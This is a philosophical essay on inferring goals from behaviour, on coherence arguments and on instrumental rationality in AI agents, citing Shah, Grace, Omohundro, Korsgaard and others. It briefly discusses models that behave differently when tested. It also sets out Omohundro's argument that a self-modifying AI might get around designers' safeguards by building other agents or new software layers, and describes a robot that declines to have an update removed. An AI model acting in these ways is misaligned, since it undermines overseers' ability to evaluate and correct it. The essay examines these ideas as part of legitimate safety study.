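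Most cases are nothing like this worst case. Someone who orders soup, for example, probably wants soup. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to David Hume's point that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be the case without a further premise.

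### What later methods assume

Methods for inferring rewards have improved a lot since 2018, but they still need such assumptions. Rawat and Rust survey what economists and computer scientists can infer once they assume a planner in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A common choice is a planner that picks better actions more often, like the robot that went left 88% of the time. An observer who assumes this planner can recover the 2-point gap between the routes' scores but not the scores themselves. Rewards of −0.13 and −2.13, the natural logarithms of the two probabilities, fit the robot's choices just as well.

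That ambiguity is harmless, but tasks with several steps have a worse one. Potential-based shaping bonuses don't change behaviour, so an observer can't tell whether the reward includes them.

The two-step planner, for example, goes right and then up whether or not shaping adds 3 for going right and subtracts 3 from both final rewards. Suppose someone walls off the second junction, so that going right ends the game, and the rewards for going left and right do not change. With the original rewards, the planner would switch to going left, for 2 points instead of 0. With the shaped rewards, it would still go right, for 3 points instead of 2. An observer who had inferred the wrong set of rewards would have predicted every move correctly until the wall went up.

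Watching the same agent in several environments can help separate its objective from its optimizer. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward function up to a constant. Researchers can also assume the reward for one action in every situation and work out the others from it, but a wrong assumption will still fit the behaviour perfectly. Or they can assume the objective and infer something else about the agent, such as its beliefs. Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving, and estimated what the players believed about where to aim.

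All of these methods depend on a model of how the agent chooses. Without one, observing the agent in more environments only reveals more of its policy, and the indifferent planner can return that fuller policy too.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume less. They use several imperfect demonstrators and, for each one, a stated limit on how far it falls short of the best possible score. Each limit rules out some reward functions, so adding demonstrators can shrink the set of candidates but never enlarge it. But somebody has to supply the limits. A reward function that gives all behaviour the same score also satisfies every limit, because no behaviour then falls short of the best, and Kim and colleagues have to take extra steps to deal with it.

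Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept that behaviour alone is not enough and add examples in which the reward is already known. They train a network on pairs of behaviour and rewards, then use it to infer the rewards behind new behaviour, including some very poor attempts at simulated robot tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) had already used tasks with known rewards to learn the planner first. Schwarzer and colleagues' method works only if the new behaviour comes from the same kind of agent as the training examples, but it avoids having to guess the planner. They cite a result by Hong and colleagues that, when actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the assumed planner can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

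Even if we know an agent's objective and it plans perfectly, we may not be able to predict its behaviour, because it also acts on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses the treatment it expects to work best. Among the patients so far, treatment A works for 40% and treatment B for 60%, and the AI has learned this correctly. Its next patients also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. The paper constructs two models of the disease that fit all the existing data. In one, A would work for 20% of the new patients and B for 80%; in the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. The AI may have learned either model, so nobody can predict its choice from its past behaviour.

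The behaviour of real language models can be similarly ambiguous. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested a model that had to move through a grid to a goal square. When the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves went towards the key. These moves fit two explanations. The model may have planned well for an objective that gave keys a little value, or its only objective may have been to reach the goal, and it planned badly because keys usually matter in such puzzles.

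*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) deals with this by inferring a range of reward functions for a language model instead of a single best guess. A wide range means that many objectives fit the model's behaviour. The method still assumes a formula for how rewards affect which answer the model prefers. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that proofs about what can be identified from behaviour usually assume that the policy does not depend on how observers collect their data. A model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently breaks that assumption.

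### The twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used a construction much like the obedient pair against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument is that a highly intelligent agent will be coherent, so it will maximize expected utility and therefore pursue some goal with dangerous single-mindedness. Shah replied that every agent maximizes expected utility for some utility function, including agents with no goal in the ordinary sense.

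His example is a robot that only twitches. Let h be the whole history of the world so far and a be the robot's next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

Every twitch the robot makes scores 1 and nothing scores higher, so the robot maximizes U perfectly. (The construction needs a small repair. If the robot is about to twitch itself off a table and break, it could give up one point to step back from the edge and earn many more later. Paying nothing after the first departure from the policy removes that option.)

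This robot does not gather resources or protect itself. A robot whose goal was to twitch as many times as possible might do both, since it can't twitch when broken or unplugged. Both robots maximize a utility function, so we can't tell whether to worry about an agent just from knowing that it maximizes one.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't close this gap, because it places no restriction on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, an agent never faces exactly the same choice twice, so its choices have little chance to conflict. Even the greedy planner's choices between 2 and 10 points, which are inconsistent if outcomes are just numbers of points, are consistent if "2 points after turning down a longer route to 10" is a different outcome from "2 points".

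Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, and he expects a system that maximizes an explicitly stored utility function to behave like a goal-directed one most of the time. He argues that these conclusions rest on facts about how people build AI, which coherence theorems don't supply, and he does not claim that AI is safe.

Some people draw the stronger conclusion that coherence may be a property of the observer's description rather than of the machine. An observer can make almost any behaviour look coherent by dividing outcomes finely enough, and can often make the same behaviour look incoherent by dividing them coarsely.

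This is partly right, but some descriptions are much better than others. "It is trying to win at chess" is short, and it helps to predict a program's moves in positions nobody has seen it play. The function U for the twitching robot predicts nothing until someone has listed what the robot would do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* summarises work by MacDermott and colleagues, who measure goal-directedness by how well a proposed utility function predicts what an agent does. By this measure, the twitching robot has no interesting goal, although U describes it perfectly. A goal is still something an observer attributes to the machine, but the observer can get it wrong.

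### Preferences inside the machine

The main reply to Shah is that coherence also depends on an agent's internal states. An agent is coherent if its actual preferences and beliefs are consistent with each other, and finding a utility function that matches its behaviour doesn't show that they are. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who gives this reply, also argues that agents with conflicting preferences are under pressure to become more coherent.

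Two delivery robots could be standing still at a junction for different reasons. One has delivered its parcel and has no further instructions. The other has one routine for going left and another for going right, and each can block the other. A utility function that rewards standing still would fit the behaviour of both robots. But only the second robot contains a conflict, and it would drive off if an engineer deleted one of the two routines.

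The internal account also settles whether the greedy planner chooses inconsistently, because the answer depends on what its program contains. If the program contains the numbers 2, 0, 10 and 1 and a line of code that compares the next rewards, its choices are inconsistent with its own table. If it contains only the instructions "left" and "up", its choices are not inconsistent, because it has no ranking to violate.

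Armstrong and Mindermann suggest in an appendix that we might learn from an agent's internals what we can't learn from its behaviour. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only four tens would beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he has the tens. The first algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. We could tell which one Alice runs by reading the code, but only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and brains and neural networks don't come with variable names.

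We can rely less on names if we can edit the machine, because edits can separate pairs that no amount of watching could. Behaviour shows only what a planner does with the agent's own reward function, which is why so many pairs fit it. If we change the 10 in the greedy planner's table to 0 and run it again, we see what it does with a different reward function. It now goes down at the second junction, because 1 is more than 0. The indifferent planner would still go up. If raising an option's number makes a machine less likely to choose it, we should read its numbers as penalties.

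To make such an edit, though, we have to know which part of the machine to change. Defenders of the internal account therefore need to say which internal states count as preferences, and they don't yet have a good answer. If they define a preference as whatever tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, they must add something about the mechanism. Otherwise, because a policy already covers every circumstance, the definition depends only on behaviour and Shah's construction applies again. Requiring a particular component, such as a stored table of scores, works for the small game but would probably imply that people have no preferences.

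Neural networks make the choice harder. A chess network that computes its scores by something like tactical reasoning has no clear boundary between its objective and its planning. One critic of the internal account compares utility to the health points of a video game character. Health points may even help doctors decide which patient to treat first, but no organ contains them. Utility could also be a useful summary with no single counterpart inside the machine.

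Researchers can already find goal locations and plans in the internal activity of some models. Whether these count as preferences presumably depends on how the rest of the system uses them.

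## The view that an objective nothing acts on is not a goal

Suppose a delivery robot has a table in its memory that gives 10 points for a delivered parcel, but no part of its program ever reads the table. An engineer might say that the robot has the goal of delivering parcels but lacks an optimizer. Some philosophers would say that it has no such goal, because they think having a goal includes some tendency to do what one believes will achieve it, and the unread table gives the robot no such tendency.

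The engineer can still divide the program into a table and a planner and edit them separately, but the robot's goals can't be separated from its pursuit of them. If she deletes the planner, the robot loses the goal of delivering parcels, not just the ability to pursue it, though the numbers in the table remain.

On this view, the greedy planner with R and the minimising planner with −R move towards the same outcomes and so have the same goals, written in two notations. The notation matters to anyone who copies the table into another machine, but it makes no difference to either agent's goals.

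But the short-sighted and far-sighted agents that make the same moves in the small game do have different goals, because they would choose differently if both prizes were one step away.

### From a desire to a vending machine

The man who sits on the windowsill while his hotel burns looks like a counterexample to this view, since he has an end but doesn't pursue it. Finlay gives an argument that would rule the case out, at least as a case of desire.

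Finlay's opponents are Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard, who think that thirst alone can't explain why someone puts coins in a vending machine. We can imagine someone who wants a drink and believes the coins will get him one, but who isn't moved to put them in, or who even tends to do whatever he believes will keep him thirsty. Such a person would plainly be going wrong. Nagel and Korsgaard infer that when the rest of us put the coins in, we are responding to a requirement of reason as well as to a desire. Finlay's reply has four steps.

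1. His opponents accept that desiring an end involves being motivated towards it.
2. Many ends are not things that anyone can do. A father who wants his children to be happy can't perform their happiness, and he would be just as satisfied if they made themselves happy.
3. So being motivated towards an end must be being motivated towards making it the case.
4. To believe that something is a means is to believe that it would help make the end the case. Motivation towards the end is therefore already motivation towards the means.

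He thinks the vending machine seems puzzling because we describe the action badly. If we asked the thirsty man what he was doing, he would probably say "getting a drink" and not mention coins.

This may seem to prove too much, because people have desires they never act on. Finlay's example is Jason, who is in love with his brother's wife, Libby, and hides it all his life. He never flirts with her or tries to damage the marriage. But when he considers a job abroad, he momentarily counts the distance from Libby against it, and then recoils from the thought. Finlay argues that desiring consists in mental activity of this kind, which can be as slight as looking for a way to get what one wants. Someone with no such activity may be disposed to desire the end, but he isn't desiring it now.

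The activity also has to progress. Looking for a means is enough until the person finds a satisfactory one. After that, he has to take a further step unless he has a competing motive. For example, a thirsty man may keep his coins because they are prized commemorative quarters. The man on the windowsill has found his means and has no competing motive, so by Finlay's standard he doesn't want to live, even if he says he does.

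An objective can therefore be a goal without ever controlling an agent's behaviour. Suppose our robot has a second table that rewards a full battery so heavily that the robot always heads for the charger. If it chooses the route that passes the customer's door over others that are equally short, the parcel table is affecting its behaviour, as Jason's love affects his career. An engineer could check this by editing the parcel table, as with the greedy planner's table.

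The argument depends on its first step, which rival theories of desire dispute. Some philosophers think a desire is a feeling or a judgment that something is good. Others think to desire an end is to have a representation of it that reinforces tendencies to behave in certain ways. On that last theory, the reward that shapes an agent in training looks rather like a desire, even if nothing in the finished agent refers to it. Finlay replies that it would be odd to say someone actively desires something he has no motivation towards. He admits he has no room to examine the rival theories properly, so this part of the case rests mostly on intuition.

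### Deriving one desire from another

Michael Smith's work supports the opposite view. The philosopher David Hume held that when we call a desire unreasonable, we are really criticising a belief behind it. One man wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds gin and tonic, but it holds gin and petrol. Another wants to buy a Picasso and doesn't realise that the painting in front of him is one. Correcting their beliefs would correct their desires.

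In *Reason and Desire*, Smith (1988) points out that this assumes that people *derive* new desires from the desires and beliefs they have. Suppose the collector wants a Picasso, knows that this painting is a Picasso, and still has no desire to buy it. We have no false belief to correct and no missing belief to supply. He is like someone who believes "p" and "if p, then q" but doesn't believe "q". Smith concludes that there is a norm for forming desires from desires and beliefs, just as there is one for forming beliefs from beliefs, and that having true beliefs is no substitute for following either norm.

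The norm needs a qualification. Smith wants money and believes he could get it by killing his wife and collecting the insurance, but he isn't irrational for not wanting to. His other desires rule that option out.

If deriving is something more than the desire and the belief, the objective and the optimizer again seem to be separate. Smith even came to accept, after doubting it, that we can imagine a person who cannot desire the means to his ends, although he isn't enraged, depressed or ill.

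The view that ends involve pursuit is compatible with a single failure to pursue one. If the collector who doesn't want this Picasso spends his weekends in auction rooms, we have good grounds for saying that he wants a Picasso. Total incapacity is a harder case. If he never looked for a Picasso, never noticed when one came up for sale and never minded missing it, I can't see what would make "he wants a Picasso" true, unless a feeling is enough.

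Smith's own account of goals supports this. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so a mismatch is a reason to change the belief, whereas a mismatch between a desire and the world is a reason to change the world. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit, and a stored number has no direction of fit by itself. The number 20 in a thermostat's memory is a reading if it drops when the room cools, and a target if the heating comes on instead. We can tell which it is only by looking at what the rest of the thermostat does with it.

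### Willing an end

Korsgaard agrees that having an end and pursuing it belong together, but she thinks the connection comes from willing the end rather than desiring it. *How We Can Be Free* (Korsgaard, 2024) starts from Kant's claim that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means in his power. To will an end is to set oneself to cause it, and means are the causes one has available. If exercise is necessary for health, someone who decides to be healthy is committed to exercising, while someone who merely wants to be healthy is not. Someone who knows of no means can still will the end, but her decision is indefinite. She has decided to do whatever she legitimately can, once she finds out what that is.

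Korsgaard's earlier essay, *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), explains why she wants the connection to lie in the will. She argues that rationalists can't explain how the instrumental principle motivates us, because if it is a truth we recognise, we might recognise it without acting on it. She also argues that empiricists can't explain how it guides us, because if our ends are just whatever moves us, we can never violate it. She hopes to avoid both problems by making the principle part of what willing is.

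Korsgaard also denies that rational requirements govern attitudes. John Broome treats modus ponens roughly as a ban on believing "P" and "P implies Q" while believing that Q is false. In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard (2009) imagines a chef who writes recipes like this. In an ordinary recipe, the cook adds salt after frying the tomatoes and mushrooms. This chef worries that the cook may have put in olives by mistake, and so writes that the cook should either add salt or have added olives earlier, which makes the recipe impossible to cook from. She says that reasoning has a direction and that its rules must specify what the reasoner should do next.

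Carroll's Tortoise never says that Z is false, so it doesn't break Broome's ban as Korsgaard states it. Its beliefs are consistent, and it fails only to conclude Z. If Korsgaard is right, someone could inspect an agent's beliefs and ends at one moment, find nothing wrong with them, and still miss a failure of rationality.

Her larger conclusions are much harder to accept. She thinks an action has to be the agent's own as well as effective, which requires the agent to act on a principle it has chosen for itself. She thinks this leads to morality. In the 1997 essay she also argues that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if there are some ends we are required to have. If all this were right, any system that really acted would be subject to morality simply because it acted.

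Korsgaard says that Kant had to prove the connection between choosing one's own principles and choosing principles fit for everyone. Kant allowed for a being that reasons superbly about how to satisfy its inclinations and never suspects that there is a moral law. People who worry about advanced AI have roughly this kind of being in mind.

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, objects to an earlier step in Korsgaard's argument. Korsgaard treats choosing as accepting a general principle about what one has reason to do, but people often choose without accepting such a principle. A teacher may skip class to go to the beach without believing that the pleasure is a reason to do so. Procrastinators are extraordinarily good at pursuing ends they disapprove of. Wallace calls this cleverness, and it suggests that a means-end disposition can work perfectly well for an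 end the agent thinks is bad.

### How much the Tortoise proves

Peter Railton looks for a similar connection in *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action* (1997). He begins with the usual assumption that two people with the same evidence and background beliefs have the same reasons to believe something, whatever their personal goals. He looks for a basis for this in what it is to believe, and then for a similar basis for practical reasons in what it is to act. Following David Velleman, he calls such arguments constitutive.

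The same approach gives a quick answer to the Tortoise. The Tortoise says that it accepts the conditional C, but it does nothing with C except have Achilles write it down. If accepting a conditional partly consists in being disposed to use it in inference, the Tortoise doesn't accept C at all. On that account, the Tortoise says it has beliefs that it lacks, much as Finlay would say that the man on the windowsill lacks a desire.

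It is tempting to conclude that instrumental reason has a special status. As Jollimore observes, philosophers often doubt that we have reason to be moral but almost never doubt that we have reason to take the means to our ends. Many call the second kind of reason automatic. Dreier's regress seems to explain why, since nobody can get the means-end disposition by acquiring one more desire. (Jollimore adds that a person need not acknowledge the rule, as long as she is motivated to act as it requires.)

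Jollimore weakens this argument by comparing it with its counterpart about belief, which is essentially Carroll's. We can't reason without following rules of inference, but nobody concludes that logic supplies all our reasons for belief. Logic has to be applied to beliefs, and it can't provide the first ones. Someone who dismisses well-supported scientific findings may be unreasonable, but Jollimore thinks calling him irrational would go too far. He suggests that we might regard someone unmoved by morality in the same way. So even if every agent needs a means-end disposition, other kinds of reasons may be just as good.

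This is compatible with Brunero's smaller conclusion that the regress gives no support to instrumentalism, the view that practical rationality consists entirely of taking the means to one's ends.

### A rule that nobody can break

If people always took the means to their ends, it would be odd to say that they *ought* to take them. *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin, 2001) illustrates the problem with the king in *The Little Prince*, who is never disobeyed because he commands only what will happen anyway. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to order one for about twenty to eight that evening.

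A theory that identifies preferences with choices is in the king's position. The economist Amartya Sen remarked that, on such a theory, a person can hardly fail to maximize her own utility unless she is inconsistent. Hubin argues that even inconsistency wouldn't make her fail. In his example, Arnold pays a dollar to sit in a Jacuzzi, then a dollar each to move to the sauna, swim in the pool, and return to the Jacuzzi. Nobody thinks he is irrational, but he behaves just like the victim of a money pump, who pays for a series of trades that bring her back to what she started with. To tell them apart, we have to assume something about what they want.

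So an agent's ends must be distinct from its behaviour. Korsgaard argues that anyone who makes this distinction also needs a rule that people ought to pursue what they really want, and so goes beyond instrumental reason. Hubin replies that this rule is just the instrumental principle.

He describes a woman, Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She tries to keep the peace because she believes it will help, but she keeps saying things that start arguments. Even if she succeeded in keeping the peace, the relationship would not improve, because that would require standing up to her mother. She could even have instrumental grounds for giving up the end itself. If a healthy relationship is impossible and pursuing it takes time that her other ends need, she would do better to stop caring about it.

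According to Hubin, Amelia's ends give her reasons, and nothing further makes them do so. He compares them to the basic rule of a legal system. A statute is valid if it meets the basic rule's tests, but the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the basic rule itself is neither valid nor invalid. People accept it, and it sets the standard for everything else, as the metre bar in Paris once did for lengths. Hubin says that a person's ultimate ends are likewise plain facts about her psychology, and that for an act to be rationally advisable is just for it to serve them.

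Hubin acknowledges that this is a modest sense of "ought". He would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense. Likewise, nobody else would have grounds to help an AI agent with a terrible objective merely because its plans were instrumentally rational.

Finlay (2008), in *Against All Reason*, goes further and denies that there is an instrumental norm of reason. A satisfactory norm must be one we could reasonably expect people to follow and one they could violate, and he argues that no version is both. This leaves only the separate requirements that come from each desire.

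The second condition causes less trouble if having an end involves only a tendency towards instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this weaker claim, that some such tendency is part of what makes something an intention, desire or action. Similarly, someone who makes grammatical mistakes is still speaking English, unless their noises follow no English rules at all. Korsgaard also says that an attempt to will something can fall short of the standards for willing. A robot that takes the better route 88% of the time can have the end of scoring well and sometimes fail to serve it, while a robot that always tosses a coin has no such end. There is probably no exact percentage at which a robot begins to have that end.

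A tendency to act is not enough for having a goal either. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined someone disposed to turn on any radio she sees turned off, and he couldn't see how this gave her any reason to do it. Hubin agrees, noting that a person may be disposed to fall asleep in department meetings without valuing it. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed. For machines, one plausible requirement is some flexibility about means. Someone who wanted the radio on would check the plug if the switch did nothing. The twitching robot has no other way to produce its twitches, so on this account it has a disposition but no goal.

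### Good means and circular preferences

An agent can meet this minimum and still be far from coherent in the sense of expected utility theory. Suppose a delivery robot has a choice of three routes and has three aims: to arrive quickly, save its battery and keep the parcel dry.

| Route | Minutes | Battery used | Chance the parcel gets wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 10 | 30% | 20% |
| Park | 15 | 10% | 30% |
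| Tunnel | 20 | 20% | 10% |

On any day only two routes are open, and the robot takes the one that does better on more of its three ends. It prefers the street to the park because the street is faster and drier. It prefers the park to the tunnel because the park is faster and uses less battery. It prefers the tunnel to the street because the tunnel is drier and uses less battery. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function over the three routes can represent them.

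The robot can work out the means to its ends. If someone shuts a gate across the route it prefers, it finds out how to open the gate. Each of its ends affects what it does, and every choice it makes serves two of them. An observer could remove the circle in its preferences by dividing the outcomes more finely, but the robot's program compares the same three figures every time and doesn't draw those distinctions.

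Nothing in the robot works towards the best overall balance of speed, battery and dryness. On the view we have been considering, an objective that nothing acts on is not a goal, so a defender of a stronger view can't say that the robot wants this balance but is failing to take the means to it.

An engineer could give the robot such an end by adding the three figures together, with a minute counting as much as one percentage point of battery or of risk, and ranking the lowest total first. The totals are then 60 for the street, 55 for the park and 50 for the tunnel, so the tunnel comes first. If a minute counts three times as much, the totals are 80, 85 and 90, and the street comes first. Either set of weights removes the circle. The means-end disposition doesn't determine which set to use, because it doesn't settle how many minutes a dry parcel is worth. Nor does it settle how to weigh a likely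 small gain against an unlikely large one, so an agent could have the disposition and also violate the independence axiom.

It also does not favour any particular end. Suppose the engineer reverses the third end, so that the robot tries to get the parcel wet, but keeps the original rule for choosing. The robot now prefers the park to both other routes, and the street to the tunnel. Its preferences are now consistent instead of circular, even though it ruins its parcels.

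## The view that losses push agents towards coherence

An agent can take the means to its ends and still have circular preferences, as the robot with the three routes does. Many people who work on AI safety nevertheless expect highly capable AI to be coherent. They argue that incoherent agents lose things they value, and that these losses give somebody a reason to fix the agents. They can accept that coherence is a fact about how an agent works and still make this argument.

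### The money pump

Yudkowsky illustrates the losses with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. A man prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose he starts with a slice of mushroom and will pay one cent to swap any slice for one he prefers. (Yudkowsky charges for only one of the swaps, but the argument is the same.)

| Swap he accepts | Slice he now has | Total paid |
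|---|---|---|
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | 1 cent |
| Pineapple for onion | Onion | 2 cents |
| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | 3 cents |

He has the same kind of slice as before and three cents less. He would agree to every swap, so a trader who repeated the cycle a hundred times would make three dollars.

Accepting the swaps is a dominated strategy, which means that another strategy was better in some respect he cares about and worse in none. He could have refused every offer and kept both his slice and his three cents. Any of the six ways to rank three toppings from best to worst would have protected him, because he would have stopped trading when he reached his favourite, so the argument doesn't favour one ranking over another. It also depends on our having described his wants correctly. Hubin's bather, who pays to go from the Jacuzzi to the sauna to the pool and back, isn't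 losing anything.

Inconsistent beliefs can be just as damaging. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. We offer him 0.8 of an apple if it lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, in return for one apple now. By his figures the offer is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so he accepts, and loses a fifth of an apple however the coin lands. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

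The coherence argument generalizes from such cases. Its premises are that any agent not maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, and that sufficiently capable AI won't pursue them.

### Machines that repair themselves

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will want to remove its own irrationalities. *AGI-08 Talk* is the transcript of a ten-minute talk he gave in March 2008. He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. It doesn't matter to him what the goal is or whether the system is a neural network or a theorem prover.

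1. A powerful system can change its own software and hardware. A faster algorithm would help it in everything it did afterwards, so almost any goal gives it a motive to improve itself.
2. A careless change might alter its goals, and it would then work against its present goals for the rest of its existence. So it will want to study itself, and to make its goals explicit, before it changes anything.
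3. Studying itself may turn up flaws. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, it will drive in circles and waste time and energy without ever improving its position by its own standards.
4. It will want to remove such flaws wherever the repair is not too expensive. In the limit, it will behave like the rational agent of economics.

Markets and evolution also select against irrationality, but Omohundro points out that they act only on weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting. The man with circular pizza preferences is safe until he meets a trader who knows about them. A system that examines its own structure could find such a flaw before anyone exploited it.

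He also thinks designers would struggle to prevent this. If they gave a system a revulsion to editing its own code, it might build other agents to run the improved version, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and edit that.

Omohundro says that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational. The robot with the three routes is an example, since each of its aims ranks the routes consistently and the circle appears only when the robot counts wins. The same thing can happen in a committee. If three directors rank three plans X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Yet company boards vote by majority, and many do well in competitive markets. Either such circles are hard to exploit in practice or majority voting has advantages that outweigh them, so we shouldn't assume that competition removes every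 flaw of this kind.

### How strong the push is

Shah's example of a twitching robot shows that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace (2021) argues in reply, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that losses can still change which kinds of behaviour are likely.

In her example, a program called Assistant-Bot offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to pay $7 for a better membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes that the extra money was for.

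One of Assistant-Bot's own preferences can count in favour of changing how it chooses, even if an observer could say that it simply likes this series of deals. Suppose that, inside the program, it wants the user to have a membership, a better membership and money, and weighs these wants differently in different comparisons. Its way of choosing then wastes money that it would prefer the user to keep.

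Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to stay much as it was, with fewer internal conflicts. A creature that is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably end up valuing it at about twelve. It probably won't acquire an unrelated desire, such as wanting to ride a dolphin. She suspects that becoming more coherent also makes agents more forceful in pursuing their goals, because they waste less effort working against themselves.

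Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this force is, but it evidently hasn't been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. Her example of human incoherence is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so this pair of preferences violates the independence axiom. Grace adds that people have built computers that quickly do things that evolution took ages to achieve, so the human record is a poor guide to what machines will do.

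Losses can make an agent more coherent by three routes. The agent may notice them and reform itself, as Omohundro describes; a training process may penalise them; or designers may foresee them and build an agent that avoids them. Grace groups training and design together, and adds that coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. The regress that stopped Carroll's Tortoise applies very differently to the three routes.

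### What a desire for coherence changes

Suppose a pizza-ordering program has a table with three entries, "onion over pineapple", "pineapple over mushroom" and "mushroom over onion", and a line of code that pays a cent to swap toppings whenever the table ranks the one on offer above the current one. We try to fix the program by adding a fourth entry, "being coherent over being incoherent".

When the trader offers onion for pineapple, the line of code looks up the two toppings in the table, finds that onion is listed as preferred to pineapple, and pays. It never looks up the fourth entry, because that entry is about coherence and the code only looks up toppings. For the same reason, it wouldn't look up a fifth entry such as "acting on the fourth entry over ignoring it". Adding that entry would make the table longer, but the program would still make the same circle of trades.

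AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021, written mainly by Grace) lists what must be true for losses to change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect that its preferences are incoherent. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough for the agent to prioritize the problem. The prospect of loss must motivate it to become coherent, and it must be able to alter its preferences.

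The pizza program meets none of these conditions. It keeps no record of past slices, doesn't count its money, and can't edit its own table. Adding another preference to the table wouldn't give it these abilities. So the regress is a serious problem for anyone who expects an agent like this to become coherent by reflecting. Omohundro avoids the problem by defining intelligent systems as ones that already choose the actions most likely to accomplish their goals.

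### How a flawed agent can repair itself

An agent needs a working means-end disposition to repair itself, but it doesn't need coherent preferences. The delivery robot shows how this could work. It takes whichever of two routes does better on more of its three aims, which makes its preferences circular.

Suppose a faulty gate at the depot keeps opening and closing, so that at any moment the robot can use only the route it has picked and one other. Turning towards the other route takes a minute and uses 1% of the battery. The robot has picked the tunnel when the park opens. Even counting the turn, the park is faster and uses less battery, so the robot turns. Then the street opens and it turns again, and then the tunnel opens and it turns back to where it started. Each lap takes 3 minutes and uses 3% of the battery, so after 30 laps the robot has used 90% of its battery and is still at the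 depot.

Now the robot can compare plans as well as routes. One plan is to take the tunnel immediately and ignore the gate. Another is to do one more lap and then take the tunnel.

| Plan | Minutes | Battery used | Chance the parcel gets wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel now | 20 | 20% | 10% |
| One more lap, then the tunnel | 23 | 23% | 10% |

Going now is better on two aims and equal on the third, so the same rule that led the robot to circle also leads it to stop. The robot doesn't need a desire to be coherent, because it already wants to save time and battery, can see that committing to a route would save both, and does what serves its aims.

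But the rule can't determine which route the robot should commit to. Committing to the street or the park would also beat another lap, and if the robot compares the three commitments with one another, it gets the same circle as before. It escapes only if something else settles the matter, such as a habit of taking the first plan that beats carrying on. Similarly, the man with the pizza can stop the pump by dropping any one of his three preferences, but his favourite then depends on which one he drops. It becomes onion if he drops his preference for mushroom over onion, pineapple if he drops onion over pineapple, and mushroom if he drops pineapple over mushroom.

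An agent can also improve itself if it takes the better option only most of the time. Suppose a robot takes the better option 88% of the time when the gap between the scores is 2 points, and more often when the gap is wider. Each morning it can install an update that triples every gap before it chooses, and it correctly estimates that installing the update is worth 2 points. It has an 88% chance of installing the update on the first morning and about a 99.8% chance of installing it by the third. After that, it treats a 2-point gap as a 6-point gap, so it takes the better option about 99.75% of the time. If someone then offers to remove the update, the robot will almost certainly decline, so the improvement tends to last. The coin-tossing robot might install the same update by luck, but it would gain nothing because it ignores the gaps.

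Grace asks whether an incoherent agent has any more reason to become coherent than to change in some other way. The man with the pizza has lost three cents, and he would rather have a mushroom slice and three cents than the slice alone, which seems to be a reason to reform. But he lost the money by making three swaps that he considered improvements. As AI Impacts notes, he could equally infer that losing money is good because it amounts to a series of good exchanges.

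A small inconsistency can also spread. If an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, it is implicitly indifferent between $1 and $2. By repeating the trades, it can move between having a little money and having a lot while being indifferent to each trade. From there it can justify making its preferences either more or less coherent. Grace observes that people do seem to become more coherent over time, and asks what would make an alien mind do the same.

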